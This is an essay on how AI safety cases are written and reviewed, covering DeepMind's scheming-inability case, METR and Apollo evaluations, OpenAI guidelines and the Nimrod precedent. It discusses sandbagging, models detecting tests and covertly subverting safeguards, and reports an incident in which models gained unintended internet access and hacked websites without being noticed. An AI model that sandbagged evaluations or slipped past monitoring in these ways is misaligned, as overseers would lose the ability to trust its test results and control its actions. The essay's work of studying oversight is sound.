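1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both situational awareness, which is knowledge about itself and its circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
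2. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both of these abilities.

The conclusion follows, because a model that could cause severe harm in this way would have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers assessed that safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or around four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. They used Assurance 2.0, which was co-invented by Bloomfield, one of the paper's co-authors. They therefore held the case to the strictest practical version of the absolute view's standard.

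The outside reviewers praised DeepMind for a clear claim, thoughtful tests and unusual openness about the structure of its argument. But they had to supply much of the safety case themselves before they could judge it.

| What they needed | What DeepMind had published | What the reviewers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | None in the safety case | Over $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident |
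| The setting | "Internal deployment", without details of teams, uses or oversight | An inference that DeepMind's staff would use the model, and possibly all of Google's 185,000 or so employees |
| Ways the model could cause harm | No full risk analysis | Two classes of risk pathway, with four pathways worked out in detail |
| How critical the case is | No assessment | High, from the severity of the harm, the possible exposure and doubts about control |

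Pathways of the first kind lead directly to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. In the second kind, today's model weakens the company's defences, either on purpose or because employees rely on it too much, and a later model exploits that weakness.

Some of these additions differ from the premises that Anna supplied for M2, which were facts she knew about the tests and the changes to the model. A reviewer cannot discover the definition of severe harm, because DeepMind has to choose one. In other work, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and said society should decide which harms were severe. By choosing their own figures, the reviewers partly decided which claim they were judging. Another team could have chosen different figures without making a mistake.

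### Two expensive accidents

The choice of definition affects one of the reviewers' main objections. DeepMind supported its first premise by arguing that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues offer two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. Both accidents happened without stealth, when someone had access to an important system and the usual controls failed.

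Only CrowdStrike caused severe harm by the reviewers' definition, since Knight Capital lost well under $1 billion. If severe harm means significant harm to humanity, CrowdStrike might not count either.

DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, while a scheming AI means to do harm and has something to hide. But the premise as written covers anything humans might do under ordinary oversight, including accidents, so the counter-examples refute it if CrowdStrike's losses count as severe. DeepMind could still try to defend a narrower premise about deliberate harm. That premise would need its own evidence, and a saboteur might need only one harmful change that looks like an honest mistake.

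Anyone could have made this objection without access to DeepMind, and the same is true of the reviewers' complaints about DeepMind's evidence. DeepMind cited two works to show that an AI needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers found that these works support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for its claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. These faults are in the text no matter who reads it, and they are the review's best evidence for the absolute view.

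### From the tests to the real world

To support its second premise, DeepMind had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks designed to require stealth or situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues judged, in words rather than numbers, how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. Good's measure is based on the same comparison.

| Ability | Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show it on DeepMind's tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it in real use |
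|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The safety case depends on the claims in the last column. The reviewers were unsure whether the tasks measured the right abilities, and how well poor results on them would predict the performance of a deployed model with other tools and more context.

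The reviewers left numbers out of their main findings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them look at it from different angles, but that the results were not directly useful. Even with a method that specifies exactly what to compare, another team could reasonably have rated some of the "weak" evidence "moderate".

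The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case is not good enough. In the first, they argued that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests, and that its stealth tests were less independent than one would expect from their number. They added that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

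In the second counter-case, they argued that DeepMind relied too much on human oversight without describing how it would work in practice. AI systems act faster than employees and may produce more than people can check. Many copies can also fail in the same way at once. Their human supervisors get tired of alerts and come to trust automatic systems too much.

The third counter-case would apply to almost any safety case made up mainly of test results. The reviewers argued that a developer must also show that its organisation and way of working are safe, as companies in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices do. Many current AI safety cases would probably fail on this point.

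### A case that the reviewers could have rejected early

Barrett and colleagues write that, with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing material. Instead, they spent part of their time filling in what DeepMind hadn't published. They added definitions and risk analyses and the case still failed, so the length of their review doesn't mean the case was nearly sufficient.

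The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. They judged it as support for a deployment decision. If it was only research, its failure by that standard is a much milder criticism. Under the absolute view, the standard can depend on the case's purpose, but someone has to state that purpose.

The reviewers didn't conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They didn't know whether DeepMind had a risk analysis or a description of its oversight in its files. On those gaps they were in the same position as Ben, the regulator who sees which premises are missing but can't find out whether they are true. A DeepMind engineer might be able to fill those gaps, but her inside knowledge couldn't support a premise that CrowdStrike's update had already disproved. DeepMind would have to change its argument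 to fix that fault.

These reviews don't establish whether access makes reviewers more likely to agree with the developer, because the reviewers also had different aims. METR set out to say whether it agreed with Anthropic's claims, while Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the bias of people who write their own safety cases. The developers, models and risks also differed. A fair test would be to give the same safety case to several teams with the same instructions but different levels of access.

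### Who can check the reviewers

Anthropic had some control over what the public learned from its reviewers. In March and May 2026, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information. Anthropic could also veto publication, but didn't. In March the reviewers reworded their description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained, and said that no major conclusion depended on the missing information. The May review had no redactions.

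The veto still matters, because readers see only the reviews that Anthropic allowed to be published. If a developer can block unfavorable reviews, published reviews that all agree with it are weaker evidence. The review terms reduced this problem by letting reviewers say publicly that they were reviewing Anthropic's reports, so people could have noticed if a review never appeared.

The reviewers also depend on developers for access to models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic give it access to their models and free use of them. That is far better than a fee, but a reviewer who offended a developer could lose the access it needs to produce useful reviews.

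### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included a review by the company's own model, Claude, but none by outsiders. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review but hadn't done so.

The public could still examine the report, and thezvi went through its argument on misalignment claim by claim. He found some claims hard to evaluate as an outsider, particularly those about Anthropic's training processes, but he could raise defeaters from public information. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would catch a badly misbehaving model. He pointed out that the company had run evaluations in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites, and that it hadn't noticed until it went back over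 the records. He also disagreed with two of the claims behind Anthropic's low rating: that its list of threats is good enough, and that harm from undetected, pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. He wrote that even if he accepted all the claims, he wouldn't rate the risk lower than "low".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review, and made no redactions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR had reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May.

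METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. This time the reviewers had much better access, with a private version of the report and extensive internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But the closer access led to a new disagreement, because they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

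METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For about 11 weeks, the reviewers studied internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The reviewers published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

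In May, the reviewers had to go beyond Anthropic's report because its evidence was too weak. In November they had much more evidence, but anyone outside Anthropic who wants to rely on that assessment has only a written argument with large gaps they can't fill. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the reviewers' work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

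METR reports that even with full access, both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put the redacted evidence together, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. If sufficiency is relative to the reviewers, a case may therefore remain insufficient even for those who have seen all the evidence. Readers without access to the redacted evidence can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

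## Review standards that follow from each view

Readers of METR's redacted November assessment have to trust the reviewers on much of it. Whether a regulator should accept such a review depends on what the regulator means by "sufficient". The absolute and relative views imply different rules for writing and reviewing safety cases, and each set of rules can partly correct the other's weaknesses.

### If the written case must stand alone

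On the absolute view, a reviewer may use only what the developer has written and the ordinary background knowledge of the field. This implies three rules:

- The developer has to include every premise, warrant and piece of evidence, or a reference that the reviewer can open.
- Any gap is a ground for rejection, even if the reviewer knows what would fill it.
- The developer has to show that each premise is true. The reviewer doesn't have to show that one is false.

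Anna would have to reject the case for M2 under these rules, although she knows that M2 is harmless. This strictness is useful because she could leave the company next month. If premise (3), that M2 can't cause H unless M can, isn't written down, nobody will think to check it when a colleague connects M2 to a search tool.

The rules also save time, because reviewers can send a case back as soon as they find a serious gap, as Barrett and colleagues could have done with DeepMind's scheming case.

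Spelling everything out makes a safety case long. A regulator can reduce this problem by counting only gaps that could change the decision, but reviewers then have to judge which ones could.

More seriously, a reviewer who looks only at the text can't discover that part of it is false. The case for M2 includes the claim that M failed 20 tasks. If the scoring script was broken, that claim is wrong, and adding the three missing premises would produce a complete case for a conclusion that may be false. Someone therefore has to check the test logs as well as the case.

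### If reviewers may complete the case

Under the relative view, Anna can accept the case, but a verdict of "sufficient" means little unless we know who reached it. The case therefore has to name its intended reviewers, or at least describe their expertise, access and time. For M2, the reviewer could be the specialist who has the test logs and three weeks to read them. That specialist would also need the record of changes.

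The verdict holds only for reviewers who fit the description. If the company refuses to show them the record of changes, or wants an answer in three days, it needs a new verdict.

Reviewers also have to record every completion they make. For M2, Anna's and Carla's records might look like this:

| Missing premise | Anna's entry | Carla's entry |
|---|---|---|
| (1) The tasks would catch a dangerous model | Chose the tasks with biologists; notes on file | Assumed |
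| (2) M tried its best | Trained M on similar tasks and it still failed; training log | Assumed |
| (3) M2 can't cause H unless M can | Read the record of every change | M2 is M under a new name; no source |

With these records, Carla's manager can see that her approval rests on assumptions and can check the false one about M2's name in a few minutes.

Reviewers should record the source of each addition, since it matters as much as the addition itself. The source might be a document, an employee, a test the reviewer ran or general knowledge. Reviewers should be particularly careful with what they learn in conversation, since Anthropic's first answer to METR about pressure on its model's chain of thought turned out to be unreliable. They should also record what they know against the case, or the record will show only the help they gave the developer.

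The record of a reviewer's assumptions will never be complete, because people often don't notice what they are assuming. An expert who repairs a faulty proof in her head may not realise she has done so. A second reviewer with a different background will make different assumptions, and comparing the two records can reveal some of them.

### A combined procedure

A regulator or a company's board could combine the two sets of rules as follows:

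1. The developer states the top-level claim, the decision it is meant to support, and the expertise, access and time that reviewers will need.
2. At least two reviewers read the written case separately. Each lists the gaps and decides whether the text supports the claim.
3. Each reviewer then uses the agreed access to investigate, and records every addition and its source.
4. Each reviewer decides whether they are justified in accepting the claim, before seeing the other's verdict.
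5. The reviewers compare their records and discuss their disagreements. They keep their original verdicts on file.
6. The developer adds the missing material to the case, and someone who didn't supply it checks the new version.

Steps 2 and 4 produce two verdicts, much as METR's ratings separate a developer's reasoning from the reviewers' agreement with its claim.

| Does the text support the claim? | Is the reviewer justified in accepting it? | Result |
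|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approve |
| No | Yes | Return the case with the reviewers' additions |
| Yes | No | Return the case with the reviewers' objection |
| No | No | Reject |

The second row covers Anna, who can tell the board that M2 is probably harmless, but the board can't approve the case until the developer has added her reasons to it. The third row covers a reviewer who knows about a new search tool that the developer left out of an otherwise convincing case.

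The reviewers work separately at first so that their lists of faults can be compared. When Greenwell and colleagues compared two such lists, they could see how much each reviewer had missed. If the two reviewers had worked together from the start, they would have produced a single list, with no way to estimate what was missing from it. Talking early also lets one confident reviewer pass an assumption on to the others.

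In the last step, a different person checks the additions, because a reviewer who has added a premise is no longer a neutral judge of it. Without this rule, a developer could submit an incomplete case, let the reviewers write the rest, and ask them to approve their own work.

### What the procedure costs

The DeepMind review took around four person-months for one safety case, and a second independent team would double that. Larger reviews are already under way. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, or up to 24 person-months if all six work full time.

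Such a review may not finish before the decision has to be made. If a company has to stop training a model until reviewers finish, a four-month review delays training by four months. If training continues, the reviewers may finish too late to affect the decision. Later versions of the same case should take less time to review if changes are well recorded, because each completion is now in the text and reviewers can concentrate on what has changed.

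Confidentiality is harder to deal with, because the most useful additions may be trade secrets or details of biological tests that would help an attacker. The developer can keep a full version for reviewers and the regulator, and publish a shorter one that marks each omission and the conclusions that depend on it. The full version might then stand alone, but readers of the public version would still depend on the reviewers for the marked conclusions.

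### The Nimrod sign-off

The Nimrod safety case is a good test of these rules because it failed despite having an independent adviser, the defence research company QinetiQ. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the case. Haddon-Cave calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's criticisms of BAE. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, since Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot duct, was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work properly and that they could sign it off.

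*The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's official report of 2009, criticises QinetiQ for signing off BAE's work on the Nimrod safety case without having read any of BAE's reports.

The stand-alone rule would have been enough to stop the Nimrod safety case. BAE had labelled the gaps in the document, so a reviewer could have found them without knowing how the aircraft's fuel system worked.

A record of completions would have helped differently, by requiring QinetiQ to write down what closed each open hazard and where it had learned this. Someone who hasn't read the reports can leave the form blank, which reveals the problem, or invent answers. People do invent answers, but a false statement about Hazard H73 is easier to check and harder to excuse than a signature on a cover page.

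Reviewers could also have used evidence from outside the safety case. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's judgment that this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still being prepared, and a reviewer required to record evidence against it could have recorded the rupture.

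Haddon-Cave's own remedy fits awkwardly with the stand-alone rule. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases" that would be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", among other things. A rule that punishes every omission could encourage the culture of "paper safety" he was attacking, in which people produce documents instead of making the aircraft safer.

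Lack of detail on minor matters was not the problem with Nimrod's safety case. A two-page summary that listed H73 as an open fire hazard would still have failed. The stand-alone rule requires a complete argument, which can be brief if it cites evidence that the reviewer can open. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea of Risk Cases.

### Reviewers who try to show that the system is unsafe

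The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, that even a reviewer who reads everything may judge a safety case too favorably. In her view, people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and reviewers who follow their argument develop the same confirmation bias. She also thinks that regulators can't realistically have the expertise to judge a different argument for every system.

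Leveson wants the people responsible for safety to try to show that the system is *unsafe*. The engineers who built it already have good reason to look for evidence that it works. An independent reviewer adds more by looking for accidents that the engineers haven't thought of. Barrett and colleagues did something similar when they wrote counter-cases against DeepMind's argument.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, asked in the same thread why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the designated engineering representatives who check civil aircraft designs for the FAA. One possible answer is that they mostly compare a design with detailed rules, which leaves less room for bias than judging an argument the manufacturer has devised. This would support Leveson, who prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience to safety cases, but there is too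 little past experience with frontier AI to base such rules on.

Defenders of safety cases have accepted part of her criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the charge that developers write safety cases only at the end of development, but find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hawkins says that a good safety case also has to examine why a system may be unsafe.

If reviewers attack a system and fail, how much that proves depends on how good they are. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a safety case has a serious flaw, which a strong reviewer would find 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. Neither reviewer raises false alarms or finds a flaw.

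| | Strong reviewer | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw before the review | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a flaw exists and the reviewer missed it | 4% | 16% |
| Chance of a flaw after finding nothing | 4.8% | 16.7% |

A finding of "no serious flaws found" is good evidence from a strong reviewer but nearly worthless from a weak one. A report with this finding is therefore useful only if it also describes the reviewers' expertise, access and time. The relative view requires reviewers to declare these, and someone who holds the absolute view needs the same declaration.

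An adversarial review also can't replace the developer's argument. If reviewers had to prove a system dangerous before anyone could reject its safety case, the burden of proof would move from the developer to them. Leveson's approach fits best in step 3 of the procedure, where reviewers look for defeaters, while the developer must still show that the system is safe.

### Whose standards apply

A reviewer also needs to know how rigorous the argument must be. Aviation engineers and AI researchers would answer this differently, and they have begun to argue about it.

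Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers should use the established methods for safety cases. People who recommend safety cases for AI usually point to their record in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is no longer a reason to use safety cases if developers keep the name but drop the methods.

They object, for example, to writing separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They also criticise the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak models, because a well-run organisation matters even more when a model is powerful and nobody fully understands it.

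OpenAI is more cautious in its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing safety cases harms researchers' judgment, and thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They think his complaint applies to a bad safety case, written at the end to approve a decision already made.

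This reply is only partly convincing. Collecting evidence throughout development would keep the safety case from being written late and as a formality, but its author would still have to argue that the system is safe, which is the task Greenblatt distrusts. Using an adversarial reviewer would address his concern better than starting earlier.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to about what can carry over from the older safety field to AI. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of that field's quantitative methods may not work well for AI, and that formal methods probably won't work for large neural networks. They also note that AI lacks the industry standards that other engineers use to derive specific safety requirements. OpenAI, for its part, wants structured documentation to be compulsory.

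Only the methods that depend on predicting the system are in doubt. A developer may be unable to show that its model will cause fewer than one catastrophe in a billion hours. But however strange the model is, the developer can still list its open hazards, write down its warrants and name the person who accepted each residual risk, so complexity does not excuse skipping these steps.

On the absolute view, complexity does not lower the standard. If nobody can write an adequate safety case for a model, the verdict should be "insufficient", and a board that wants to go ahead anyway should record that it did so without an adequate case. If the board instead relaxes the standard until the case passes, later readers will think the developer had shown more than it had.

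Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. Some AI safety cases include only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, and leave out lesser harms from the same cause. Which harms to include is a choice, like the definition of severe harm that DeepMind doesn't give, so reviewers can't work it out for themselves. The regulator or the board has to make that choice before the review starts and state it in the top-level claim.

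### What OpenAI asks its reviewers to find

A company can require a review without saying what the reviewers must conclude. For example, the rule "Three managers shall read the safety case" is satisfied once they have read it, even if they find it unconvincing. A stricter rule would let the model proceed only if three managers each find that the case supports the claim. The Nimrod project had the first kind of review, at least on paper.

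OpenAI's September guidelines contain both kinds of rule. OpenAI wants companies to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Several senior leaders should review the safety case, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Each can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case, and it counts in their performance reviews.

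If every leader has a veto, one sceptic can stop a run, which protects against a majority that has talked itself into optimism. But the veto rule doesn't specify when a leader should use it. One leader might veto any case with a gap, and another only a model that seems dangerous, so they could agree about a case's faults and still vote differently.

Other parts of the guidelines are more definite. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected training should pause automatically. Developers should also track whether models recognise that someone is testing them and set thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Because these rules require a particular result, two reviewers who apply them should usually agree.

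The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training. This partly addresses a complaint Feakins and colleagues made in March, that AI safety cases dealt with little except deployment. But a safety case for one stage of training is also the kind of separate component they warned against.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Reviewers must evaluate "whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

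OpenAI's reviewers must conclude that the protections are sufficient, not just carry out a review, and the two views disagree about what "sufficient" means. On the absolute view, reviewers should ask whether the written case shows that the protections are enough, while on the relative view they may rely on what they know as insiders. OpenAI's staff know a great deal that no document contains, so the two readings could easily lead to different decisions.

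InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have since proposed a similar test for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits.

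The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If reviewers have to take the developer's word for which level a model has reached, they can't complete the first step of the argument.

### Embedded evaluators

Companies have begun to let outside reviewers work in their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic admitted six METR employees and gave them roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly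 question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to have specialist expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. Independence means holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. These criteria come close to the declaration that the relative view requires, because they describe the reviewers for whom Anthropic expects its evidence to be sufficient.

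Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that regulators choose the examiners, while AI companies choose their own evaluators. A company can therefore pick honest reviewers who share its assumptions and will fill the gaps in its safety case the way it would like.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Each has a different job, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out.

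| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

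Apollo's task is the closest to a required finding. It has to assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo could find any of these claims false, or say it can't tell.

Apollo's terms also include something close to a record of completions. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Readers should be able to tell a confirmed fact from a missing one, but the rule gives OpenAI a way to keep an employee's warning out of the report.

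Critics say OpenAI's evaluators have much narrower access than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

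Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the outside team. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

These limits are particularly damaging for the relative view, which requires that reviewers would notice if no true premise could fill a gap. An approved employee can supply the missing premise, while a colleague who knows it is false may not be approved for interview. Von Arx says interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots", but a developer that selects the employees can leave those blind spots in place without lying.

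As thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. If the November account requires reviewers to find protections sufficient before a model moves on, someone outside the company should be able to confirm that they did and see what they based the finding on. Transluce may provide some of this outside confirmation in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to look at how test results affect decisions to release models.

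### What the law asks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes the approach named in the title of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims about risks and about how well those methods work. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

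Under such an approach, a company largely writes the standard for its own review. An auditor can confirm that the company ran every test it promised, but those tests may still be useless, as the 20 tasks for M2 would be if even a dangerous model failed them. Checking whether the company's methods work is much more demanding, and it requires someone to decide what counts as working.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, commits OpenAI to independent assessments of its safety controls. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the new evaluators as support for that commitment. Here too, an assessor could describe the controls accurately without deciding whether they are sufficient.

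OpenAI has also backed two California bills on the review process. SB 813 concerns the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 concerns standards for AI auditors. Standards for auditors would help with the relative view's hardest practical problem, deciding who counts as a competent reviewer. But competence alone would not prevent another Nimrod, since QinetiQ was a competent organisation. To do that, a law would also have to make auditors state whether the written case supports its claim and list anything they had to add before they could accept it.

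## AI systems as reviewers, and arguments too hard for people to check

Suppose an AI system writes the safety case for M2. To support premise (3), that M2 can't cause H unless M can, it adds a 400-page analysis of how the later training changed the model's internal workings. Ben, the regulator, now has full access and plenty of time, but he can't follow the analysis. It may prove the premise, or contain a mistake that he would never notice.

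If sufficiency is relative to the reviewer, Ben has to notice when nothing true would complete the case. He could do that as long as he understood what was missing. When the author knows far more than he does, he may be unable to tell whether a gap can be filled, because a true explanation and a plausible false one look the same to him. Human experts can cause this problem too, as Mochizuki did with his 500 pages, but AI systems can write such arguments much faster than people can check them. One proposed remedy is to have AI systems do some of the reviewing.

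### What language models find in safety cases

Engineers have mostly tried language models as a source of defeaters. For *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), Viger's team assessed 171 defeaters that GPT-4 had generated for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. A good defeater had to state what might be wrong, where in the argument it applied and why it mattered. About 52% gave concrete information on all three, and about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

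Eight practitioners then used the method while working on safety cases, and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to those cases. In this study, people alone found about 23% of the defeaters, and the model alone found about 30%. This is a good reason to use both, although eight people is a small sample.

Viger argues that a model's mistakes do little harm here, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. To illustrate the dangerous kind of mistake, he imagines an engineer who asks a model whether his car's automatic brakes are safe at night. The model says they are because of the car's infrared sensors, but the car has none. Like Carla, the model has filled the gap with a false premise. Viger's argument works only if models do nothing more than raise doubts. Someone also has to decide when the developer has answered a doubt, and a model doing that job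 could dismiss a real defeater by relying on a false premise.

It is also hard to say what counts as a good defeater. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured the agreement between two human reviewers who had already marked the same GPT-4 defeaters. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values from -0.02 to 0.44. The reviewers gave the same mark to the reasons in the cruise-control defeaters 42 times out of 75, slightly less often than expected by chance.

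Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program mainly on the defeaters that the reviewers agreed about, and tested it on the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.84 against the two reviewers together, but only 0.43 to 0.69 against either one alone. It gave the top mark to 169 of the 184 answers it judged in the test, while the two reviewers gave that mark to 102 and 125. The program was therefore lenient and consistent, but not necessarily right, although Rohlinger and colleagues present it as more objective than people. It also agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other, but this means little because the test defeaters were chosen for the reviewers' disagreement about them.

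Reviewing a whole safety case is harder. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 and early 2025 write 960 reviews of four published cases. They had no human reviews for comparison, so one team member rated each review from 1 (best) to 5. With detailed instructions and a worked example, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 1.9 and 3 for usefulness, depending on the type of check. It did best on formal errors such as duplicate labels. The four models' scores for the same safety cases agreed about as often as chance would predict.

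One of the cases, for a pump that gives patients painkillers, used the label G3 for two claims: that the designers had dealt with overinfusion and that they had dealt with underinfusion. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the overinfusion claim had no support. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that neither claim did. All four models also missed some claims openly marked as undeveloped, the kind of gap a reviewer needed to catch in the Nimrod safety case.

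The models also objected to evidence in outside documents they had not been given. Yu and colleagues count these objections as errors, because professionals who have the documents would see no problem. But under the stand-alone rule, a reference counts only if the reviewer can open it, so the objections had some merit.

The models found some real gaps, missed others and invented a few. These studies mostly tested whether models could find faults, so they don't measure how often a model would fill a gap with a false claim if asked to complete a case.

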